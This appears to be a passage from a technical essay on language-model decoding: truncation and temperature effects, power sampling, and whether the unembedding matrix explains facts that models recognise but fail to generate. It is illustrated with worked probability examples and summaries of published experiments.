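Suppose that after the question about *The Origin of Species*, a model gives "Alfred" a probability of 0.60, "Thomas" 0.25, "John" 0.11 and "Charles" 0.04. Plain sampling misses "Charles" 96% of the time, so the chance of drawing it at least once in 16 tries is $1 - 0.96^{16}$, or 48%.

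| Setting | Alfred | Thomas | John | Charles | "Charles" at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60% | 25% | 11% | 4% | 48% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 71.6% | 20.5% | 6.3% | 1.5% | 21% |
| Temperature 1.3 | 52.5% | 26.8% | 14.2% | 6.5% | 66% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 62.5% | 26.0% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% |

Top-p removes "Charles" because the other three tokens already add up to 0.96. Top-k with k = 3 would do the same.

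The order in which the system applies temperature and top-p can also matter. With p = 0.97, top-p on its own keeps all four tokens. If the system first lowers the temperature to 0.7, the probabilities of the first three add up to 98.5%, so top-p removes "Charles".

An answer of several tokens can appear only if truncation keeps every one of them. The first token is the most likely to be removed. In more than half of Llama-3.1 8B's errors in the cueing experiments, the correct answer's first token was outside the top-p set for p = 0.95.

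### What 1,000 failed draws show

If an answer has probability $q$, all of $n$ independent draws miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. For 1,000 draws, this falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.003. So if an answer never appears in 1,000 draws, as in the extreme case that Gekhman and colleagues describe, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 0.3%. Its probability may still be above zero, since 1,000 draws would miss an answer with a probability of 0.1% in 37% of cases. If an answer is missing from 16 draws, the same upper bound is 17%.

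The 95% applies to a question that researchers choose in advance. If they draw 1,000 answers to each of 100 questions, and the right answer to each has a probability of 0.3%, they should expect about five questions to get no right answers, and those five would make striking examples.

The limit also applies to the distribution that produced the draws, which may differ from the model's own. With top-p at 0.95, "Charles" would never appear in a million draws, although the model gives it a probability of 4%. Anyone who can see the logits can avoid this by adding the right answer to the text and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This gives the exact probability of those tokens, however small, but the calculation has to be repeated for every other wording of the answer.

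### What truncation gains and costs

A nonsensical token is a bigger risk in a long text than in a short answer. Suppose the tokens that make no sense in context have a combined probability of 0.1% at every step. A two-token answer then has a 0.2% chance of containing at least one of them, while a 1,000-token text has a 63% chance. Everything the model writes after such a token also depends on it.

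La Rosa had 13 open models reason in writing before answering school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. The loss came from responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not from more wrong answers. La Rosa tried truncation on four of these six models, and it recovered most of the loss. The best rule for each task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

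At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, truncation did not clearly help the six models that had kept their accuracy and went through the same tests. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but 50 questions per task are too few to rule out a gain of up to 9 points. Truncation probably helps even less with short factual answers at ordinary temperatures, because short answers have fewer steps at which the text can go wrong.

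In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over books, news reports and Wikipedia articles to measure how often truncation would have removed the token the human writer used. Top-p removed 3.9% of these tokens at p = 0.95 and 8.0% at p = 0.9. Top-k removed 8.1% at k = 50 and 18.1% at k = 10. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, a disproportionate share of the removed tokens belonged to content words, such as nouns and verbs.

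Their measurements also suggest that unlikely tokens are not mostly mistakes. In one comparison, top-p at 0.9 cut off tokens that held 8% of the models' probability on average, and human writers used those tokens 8.8% of the time. If those tokens were mainly errors, writers would have used them much less often than the models predicted. This average could still hide errors among the rarest tokens.

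Other truncation rules remove fewer of the writers' tokens. A rule that keeps every token with a probability above 0.03% removed 4.2% of them and kept 91 tokens on average, while top-p at 0.95 removed 4.7% and kept 211. The 0.03% rule would also keep "Charles" in the example, as would min-p, which keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. At the common fraction of 0.05, min-p's cut-off in the example is 3%.

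### What a probability threshold guarantees

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave truncation a theoretical justification. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of the next token and $\hat{p}$ the model's. Assume that the model never gives any token less than a share $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Then for any token $i$,

$$\hat{p}_i = 1 - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat{p}_j \le 1 - e^{-\delta} \sum_{j \ne i} p^*_j$$

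If token $i$ can't occur in this context, the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to one, so $\hat{p}_i$ is at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$. Every token above that threshold therefore has a true probability above zero. If the model always gives tokens at least 95% of their true probability, the threshold is 5%.

A token below this threshold can still be right, as "Charles" is with 4%. The assumption behind the guarantee is also demanding, since a model would have to avoid greatly underestimating the probability of any token in the vocabulary.

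The softmax bottleneck gives some impossible tokens too much probability, and its errors tend to fall on rare tokens. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that models write well despite the bottleneck because truncation removes many of these errors.

### Using W to judge unlikely tokens

A threshold can't help when an impossible token outranks a possible one, because removing the first also removes the second. Finlayson and colleagues' basis-aware sampling tries to tell them apart with the unembedding matrix. As in the discussion of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the hidden state is $W^\top(\hat{p} - p^*)$, averaged over everything that could come next. If training has found the best hidden state for this context, the slope is zero:

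$$W^\top \hat{p} = W^\top p^*$$

Each side is an average of the rows of $W$, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so the true distribution must have the same average row as the model's. Under the earlier assumption, no token's true probability can exceed $e^{\delta}$ times the model's. The method checks whether any distribution meets both conditions while giving token $i$ a probability of zero. If none does, the token's true probability must be above zero, and the method keeps it.

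Their toy example has d = 1 and three tokens, and no true probability can exceed 1.9 times the model's. The average row is about 0.585.

| Token | Row of W | Model's probability | What the other two would need if this one were impossible | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.70 and 0.30, both within the limits | Reject |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | One probability above 1 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.78 for token 1, whose limit is 0.63 | Keep |

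The method keeps the token with a probability of 0.17 and rejects the one with 0.33. A threshold based on the same assumption would be 47% and would keep only the second token. A rejected token may still be possible, since rejection means only that the method did not prove it possible.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. The exact calculation took more than a minute, so they used only about 20 of the most important directions in $W$, which took about a second. At restrictive settings close to greedy decoding, their basis-aware method beat a comparable threshold rule in all four model sizes, by 1.8 to 2.8 points on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. Adding directions raised the score, so the information in $W$ probably contributed. When each method used its best settings, none won consistently. Human judges preferred the basis-aware texts by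 43% to 38% in one comparison and by 48% to 47% in another.

Later truncation rules have been simpler. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the sorted logits at a sharp drop, so temperature doesn't affect which tokens it keeps, but it doesn't use $W$. Nobody appears to have published a test of basis-aware sampling on a recent large model. Its central assumption, that each context's hidden state is the best possible, is also doubtful because the same layers compute the hidden states for all contexts.

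Even a perfect version of the method would do little to remove factual errors, because the "true" distribution here is that of written text, and people do sometimes write that Wallace was the author. "Alfred" would have nonzero probability in that distribution, so the method would be right to keep it.

### Sharpening whole answers instead of single tokens

Lowering the temperature makes sampling favour the most probable next token more strongly, without taking into account what follows. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.4 and "John" 0.6. "Darwin" is certain to follow "Charles", while three surnames are equally likely to follow "John". "Charles Darwin" is then the most probable full name, at 0.4 compared with 0.2 for each of the others, but a lower temperature makes the model more likely to start with "John".

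Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The squares are 0.16 for "Charles" and 0.36 for "John", so the chance of "Charles Darwin" falls from 40% to 31%. If we square and rescale the probabilities of the complete answers instead, the squares are 0.16 for "Charles Darwin" and 0.04 for each of the three Johns, so the chance of "Charles Darwin" rises to 57%.

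Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove the general point. The sharpened distribution over whole answers, called the power distribution, is

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{P(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y')^\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ above 1. Its weight for a first token $v$ is a sum of powers over all the ways $r$ to continue, whereas a temperature of $1/\alpha$ gives the power of a sum:

$$\text{power distribution: } \sum_{r} P(v, r)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_{r} P(v, r)\Big)^\alpha$$

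The sum of powers gives more weight to a token that leads to one very probable text than to a token that leads to many less probable ones. As $\alpha$ grows, the power distribution approaches the most probable complete answer, while low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which revises a text at random many times. Their sampler writes 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable the model finds both, and does this ten times before writing the next block. In the simplest case, where the unaltered model rewrites the whole answer, the chance of acceptance is

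$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the sampler always accepts a change from "John Gould" to "Charles Darwin" but accepts the reverse change only half the time. After enough steps, each answer appears in proportion to its squared probability. On mathematics problems, the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

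Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$ and compared the results with those of the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics. GPQA contains science questions, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
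| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning or beat it, but in each row, lowering the temperature alone achieved at least two-thirds of the gain over plain sampling. The HumanEval comparison is also weak, because training on mathematics had made Phi worse at programming.

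### Does the gain come from sharpening?

Later work casts doubt on the explanation. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution by extending many texts in parallel, and runs 7 to 40 times faster. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that neither this method nor Karan and Du's reaches the power distribution in a realistic number of steps. After 64 tokens, only about eight of 64 parallel texts still had substantial weight.

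They then tried a much cruder rule that resembles beam search. It samples 16 texts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the rule scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting probable texts.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more faithfully. Accuracy on GPQA was 41.0% for the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 35.1% at a low temperature, and 29.2% for Phi-3.5-mini, compared with 29.4%. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended up producing overly short outputs, much as exact search returned empty translations.

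In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's power sampling on three newer base models. Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, but brought no consistent gain over greedy decoding on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Given eight tries per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 MATH problems with power sampling and 408 without it. Power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in a few tries.

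They also let the base model write the AIME solutions, but wherever its top-ranked token differed from that of a version trained by reinforcement learning, they used the trained version's token. This affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Starting the reply with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. On hard problems, a few tokens that the base model doesn't rank first can therefore matter more than sharpening its probability distribution.

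These experiments cover mathematics, programming and science, not short factual answers. Sharpening helps with facts when the right answer is already the most probable one, but makes a less probable answer even rarer. If the four names in the first example were complete answers, sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ would cut the probability of "Charles" from 4% to 0.002%.

### Finding the right answer and picking it out

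The more samples a system draws, the more likely it is that at least one is right. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues on tasks with checkable answers, where the share of problems solved by at least one sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples.

A user who needs one answer still has to know which sample to trust. In the first example, 100 plain draws have a 98% chance of including "Charles" at least once, but on average about 60 of them are "Alfred" and about four are "Charles". Choosing the most common answer would give "Alfred", and drawing more samples would make that result more certain.

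An outside check can help, but it has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sampled answers are right, and a checker accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. It would accept 48 wrong answers, so fewer than half of the accepted answers would be right.

Sharpening can make a vote among samples worse. Suppose "Charles Darwin", "Darwin" and "C. R. Darwin" have probabilities of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12 as complete answers, while "Alfred Russel Wallace" has 0.30. The three right forms together are 1.7 times as probable as the wrong answer. With $\alpha = 4$, the wrong answer becomes 2.25 times as probable as all three together, because sharpening favors the single most probable text even when several others give the same answer.

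In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in reasoning problems, where different solutions can lead to the same answer. They drew eight solutions per problem and compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted each solution as the power distribution would. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 34.1% to 15.7%.

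In one setting, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct solution from 43.3% to 46.4%. But the right answer's average lead over the most popular wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2, because the wrong answer gained even more. A vote that instead weighted solutions by their rank and limited the advantage of the top ones beat the ordinary vote in five of the nine combinations and never fell more than about one point behind it.

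## Can the output layer explain facts that models rank correctly but do not generate?

Drawing more samples doesn't help if the right answer has almost no chance of appearing. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts like this, where the model doesn't generate the right answer but a classifier on its hidden states ranks that answer above every alternative. If the output layer loses facts, the loss should show up in these cases.

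They asked the assistant versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions each. The questions were of four types: who wrote a book, who someone is married to, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. Each has a single clear answer that is hard to guess.

### Ranking pairs of answers

For each question, the model generated one answer greedily and 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the listed answer. For 64% of the questions, the listed answer was missing from the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

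They define knowledge by how well a score ranks these candidates. If $S(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, then

$$K(q) = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(q, a_{\text{right}}) > S(q, a_{\text{wrong}})}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

When K is 1, the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, which the paper calls full knowledge.

K depends on the score, and the paper compares four. Two use the probability that the model writes the answer, with and without length normalisation. The third, P(True), comes from a separate prompt that shows the question with a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B):

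$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

The fourth score comes from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions. Its input is the hidden state for the question followed by the proposed answer, taken from the layer that worked best on a development set.

One question for Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58.

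| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

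"Volvo" did turn up among the 1,000 samples, but "Volvo Buses" never did.

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. P(True) was always the best of the other three, and the probe's K was on average 40% higher than P(True)'s in relative terms. Both the probe and P(True) judge an answer that is already in the text, so the 40% compares two ways of recognising a right answer and does not measure the difference between knowing an answer and writing it.

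### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the listed answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The share fell to 7.2% when they also required that no sample was right in any wording and that the listed answer had a probability below 1%.

This is far more than chance would produce. Going by the paper's counts, each question about spouses had more than 200 different candidates, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 0.5% of the time.

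These cases are still a minority of the failures. All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of questions, and the probe identified the right answer for only about one in eight of those. When the probe chose among the samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. When the candidates always included the listed answer, accuracy reached 32.0%, so the probe still failed to pick the right answer for most questions.

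### Could the missing tokens ever win?

Unargmaxable tokens are an unlikely cause, because most of these names and companies probably consist of tokens that rank first in some context. The models' greedy answers could confirm this for many tokens, since greedy decoding only outputs tokens that rank first.

An unargmaxable token wouldn't fully explain the missing answers, because a token that can never rank first can still be sampled. The right answers in question have almost no probability, so they are not close seconds that greedy decoding passes over.

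This test is narrow, however. $W$ could give "Volvo" a high score in one context and misread the hidden state in another.

### The probe reads a state that already contains the answer

The model uses $W$ to compute the first answer token from $h(q)$, the final hidden state after the question alone. That state might not contain the answer, even if the probe can detect which answer is correct.

Suppose a model has learned from texts about Darwin that he wrote *The Origin of Species*, but has rarely seen a text that names the book before its author. Once "Charles Darwin" is in the text, the earlier layers can retrieve his books and match one to the title. Without his name, they have to retrieve the author from the title, and they may fail.

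In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took facts from Wikipedia passages and asked models about them in both directions. A direct question asks for the item that came later in the passage, and a reverse question asks for the one that came first. Among facts that other tests suggested GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and nine did better on them. The models therefore had extra difficulty with reverse questions only when they had to produce the answer themselves.

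Another doubt about *Inside-Out* is that its probe may have learned partly to recognize the form of a listed answer. Its right training examples were all greedy answers that exactly matched the listed form, while its wrong examples were sampled at a temperature of 2. The probe can't simply have learned which answers the model finds probable, because it ranked some very improbable ones first. But the answers added to the test candidates were also in the listed form, while the wrong candidates were the model's own samples. Including answers listed for other questions as wrong candidates would show how much the form helped the probe.

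Villuri and colleagues go further, arguing that a study of freely written answers cannot establish hidden knowledge unless it rules out clues in the visible text. Their evidence comes from logic problems, where such clues were strong. Names contain fewer clues, but a classifier that sees only the question and the proposed answer would still be a useful comparison.

### The same matrix can recognise the answer

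P(True) also uses the unembedding matrix $W$. Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" almost no probability as an answer, but when the prompt included it as a proposed answer, the same $W$ gave the token for "correct" a probability of 0.98. P(True) also ranked answers better than the answers' own probabilities did in every combination of model and question type. So for many facts, the model can recognize an answer it fails to generate, without any change to $W$.

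This doesn't rule out a problem with the output layer's rows for the names. P(True) depends only on the rows for "A" and "B", which could work well even if the row for "Volvo" is faulty.

The output layer could also explain some of the probe's lead over P(True). In early experiments, Gekhman and colleagues probed the hidden states from the prompt that asks whether an answer is correct, so the probe and P(True) were scoring the same text. The probe did about as well as before. A constant bias towards "A", which a new threshold could correct, would not explain the lead, because K compares answers to the same question and the bias would raise all their scores equally.

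But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and could use the best layer, while P(True) used the final layer and no training. Fitting new rows of $W$ for "A" and "B" to the final hidden states would make the comparison fairer. If this closed the gap, $W$ would explain why the model judges proposed answers less well than the probe, but it would remain unclear why the model doesn't generate the correct ones.

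### Does a larger vocabulary mean a larger gap?

If the softmax bottleneck caused the gap, models with more tokens per dimension should have larger gaps. The three models' hidden states have between about 3,600 and 4,100 dimensions, but their vocabularies differ in size by a factor of eight. The last three columns give accuracy on the questions.

| Model | Vocabulary | Probe's lead over the best output score | Greedy answer | Probe's choice among samples | Probe's choice with the listed answer added |
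|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | about 32,000 | about 49% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | about 128,000 | 14% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 34.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 256,000 | 57% | 22.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |

(The paper states the leads for Llama and Gemma. The value for Mistral follows from the 40% average.)

Mistral should have the smallest gap, but its gap is more than three times Llama's. The last two columns are closer to what the bottleneck would affect, because they show how much the probe gains from right answers that the model didn't sample. The gain is 11.9 percentage points for Mistral, 9.1 for Llama and 3.9 for Gemma, so it shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

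Three models are too few to prove much, and they also differ in training data and methods. Two unrelated quantities would rank three models in exactly opposite orders one time in six. Llama's gap is only 14% partly because P(True) works well in that model, and the gap is considerably larger when the comparison uses answer probabilities. The results don't support the bottleneck explanation, but a real test would need models that differ only in vocabulary or width.

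### Reasoning recovers answers through an unchanged W

If $W$ couldn't express a fact, letting the model write other text first shouldn't help. Calderon and colleagues tested this on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. They count a fact as encoded if the model, given the original passage up to the fact, supplies it more than half the time, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. They count it as known if, without the passage, the model answers each of four questions (two direct and two reverse) correctly more than half the time.

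Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, 11% to 12% of the facts were encoded but not known. Across the models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

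Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but counts as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, 99% of facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known, even though no task was harder than another. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, so the effect is smaller.

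The comparison with and without reasoning doesn't have this problem, because both conditions use the same four questions. Some borderline facts would pass on a second attempt even without reasoning, but probably too few to explain a recovery rate of 40% to 65%.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied three models that let users switch reasoning on and off. One of their two tests used the same four question types as *Inside-Out*. For all three models, reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in up to 100 samples, and in some cases nearly doubled it. So reasoning brought out answers that direct sampling hardly ever reached, rather than only making likely answers more likely.

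Even meaningless text helped. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other test. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

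The filler contains no clue to the answer and $W$ stays the same, so the extra positions must have let the earlier layers compute a more useful hidden state.

Related facts helped more than filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". Its reasoning listed the ten kings. The researchers took the facts from that reasoning, removed those that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model then answered correctly, but when filler replaced the facts, it named the seventh king.

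An unfinished search for the fact is the simpler explanation of these results, though they don't prove that the answer was missing from the hidden state right after the question. The answer could have been there in a direction that $W$ doesn't read, and the extra computation could have moved it, but it is hard to see why that would take hundreds of tokens of filler or a list of other kings. Supplying a correct first token also leaves $W$ unchanged, and in experiments by Sok and colleagues it fixed about three-fifths of the errors that repeated reasoning could solve.

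*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concludes that by default they don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

### Naming a god and recognising one

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) directly blame the unembedding matrix. They tested 18 open models on 270 mythological figures, one from each of ten cultures for each of 27 roles, such as the sun god. A probe predicted a figure's culture from the hidden states. In two other tests, the models had to choose the right figure from ten options and to name it without options.

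| Model | Probe identifies the culture | Model chooses the figure | Model names the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 69% | 96% | 42% |
| Average of 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Given a prompt such as "Thor embodies the role of the supreme sky god", the probe predicts "Norse". The prompt already contains the figure's name, and a classifier given only the letters of that name gets 60% right. In the naming task, the model must instead produce "Thor" from the culture and the role.

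Most of the drop also occurs between two tasks that both use $W$. Average accuracy is 67% in the choice task, where the model's answer is the option letter with the highest score, and it falls by another 41 points when the model has to write the name. Five of the 18 models chose the right figure more often than the probe identified the culture, so the probe's accuracy is not an upper limit on what $W$ can express.

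Some of the "wrong" names may be reasonable too. The listed answer for the Norse supreme sky god is Thor, although Chelombitko and colleagues note that the chief sky god is Odin. A model that writes "Odin" gets no credit, but it could still pick Thor in the choice task, where Thor is the only Norse option. Such cases would lower the naming score even if the output layer lost no information.

Their causal experiment doesn't show that $W$ is responsible either. They copied hidden states from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another, which changed the preferred name most often in the last quarter of the network. But $W$ computes the output from the final state, so replacing that state changes the output whether or not $W$ works well.

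### Right answers just below the top

Some right answers do score high in the logits. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving "Olympia" a high probability. When they tested Llama-3-8B on questions drawn from the database DBpedia, a token from the right answer was the highest-scoring token 17.2% of the time and among the top five 57.9% of the time.

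These numbers overstate what the model knows, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Winning" would count for "Darwin". With k = 100, the share of questions with a match was 90.5% for the most common entities and 87.1% for the rarest, while the model's greedy accuracy fell by almost half, from 9.8% to 5.1%. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that models store rare facts but fail to express them. Accidental matches could also explain why the share fell so little, since they would vary little with how common an entity is. Scoring each question's top tokens against the answer to a different question would show how many matches are accidental.

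Another of their experiments avoids the loose matching. The prompt allowed the model to answer "unsure", and they blocked the tokens for that reply during decoding. On common DBpedia entities, this raised accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B. In the recovered cases, the right answer had ranked below "unsure" but above the other names, so $W$ was using the relevant information. The model had missed these answers because declining to answer scored higher, whereas the missing answers in *Inside-Out* had almost no probability.

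### Evidence that would implicate the output layer

Showing that $W$ is responsible for a missing fact would require finding the fact in $h(q)$ on a question where the logits rank it poorly. An ordinary probe needs several training questions for each name, so it can do this only for answers that recur, such as record labels and manufacturers. Authors and spouses rarely do. One could then compare the probe's choices with the logits for the same names, after correcting for names that the model favours in general. The comparison would also need a classifier given only the question, because a large record label is a good guess for many famous singers.

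Another method works for names that don't recur. Freeze the whole model and train a small correction between the hidden state and $W$:

$$\ell' = W(I + UV^\top)\,h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $U$ and $V$ each have d rows and only a few columns. Train the correction on one set of facts and test it on others with different answers. The training questions don't contain the test facts, so if the right names now overtake wrong names of the same kind, the information must have been in $h$ and $W$ must have misread it. If they don't, the result is less clear, since the answer could be absent or stored in a form that a simple correction can't convert.

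In the closest published experiment, He and colleagues swapped $W$ between training checkpoints, but the simple facts they tested were capital cities, which the fully trained model already got right almost every time. Published tests of this kind on facts that a model gets wrong are hard to find. The questions on which the *Inside-Out* probe ranked first an answer the model never sampled would be a good place to start.
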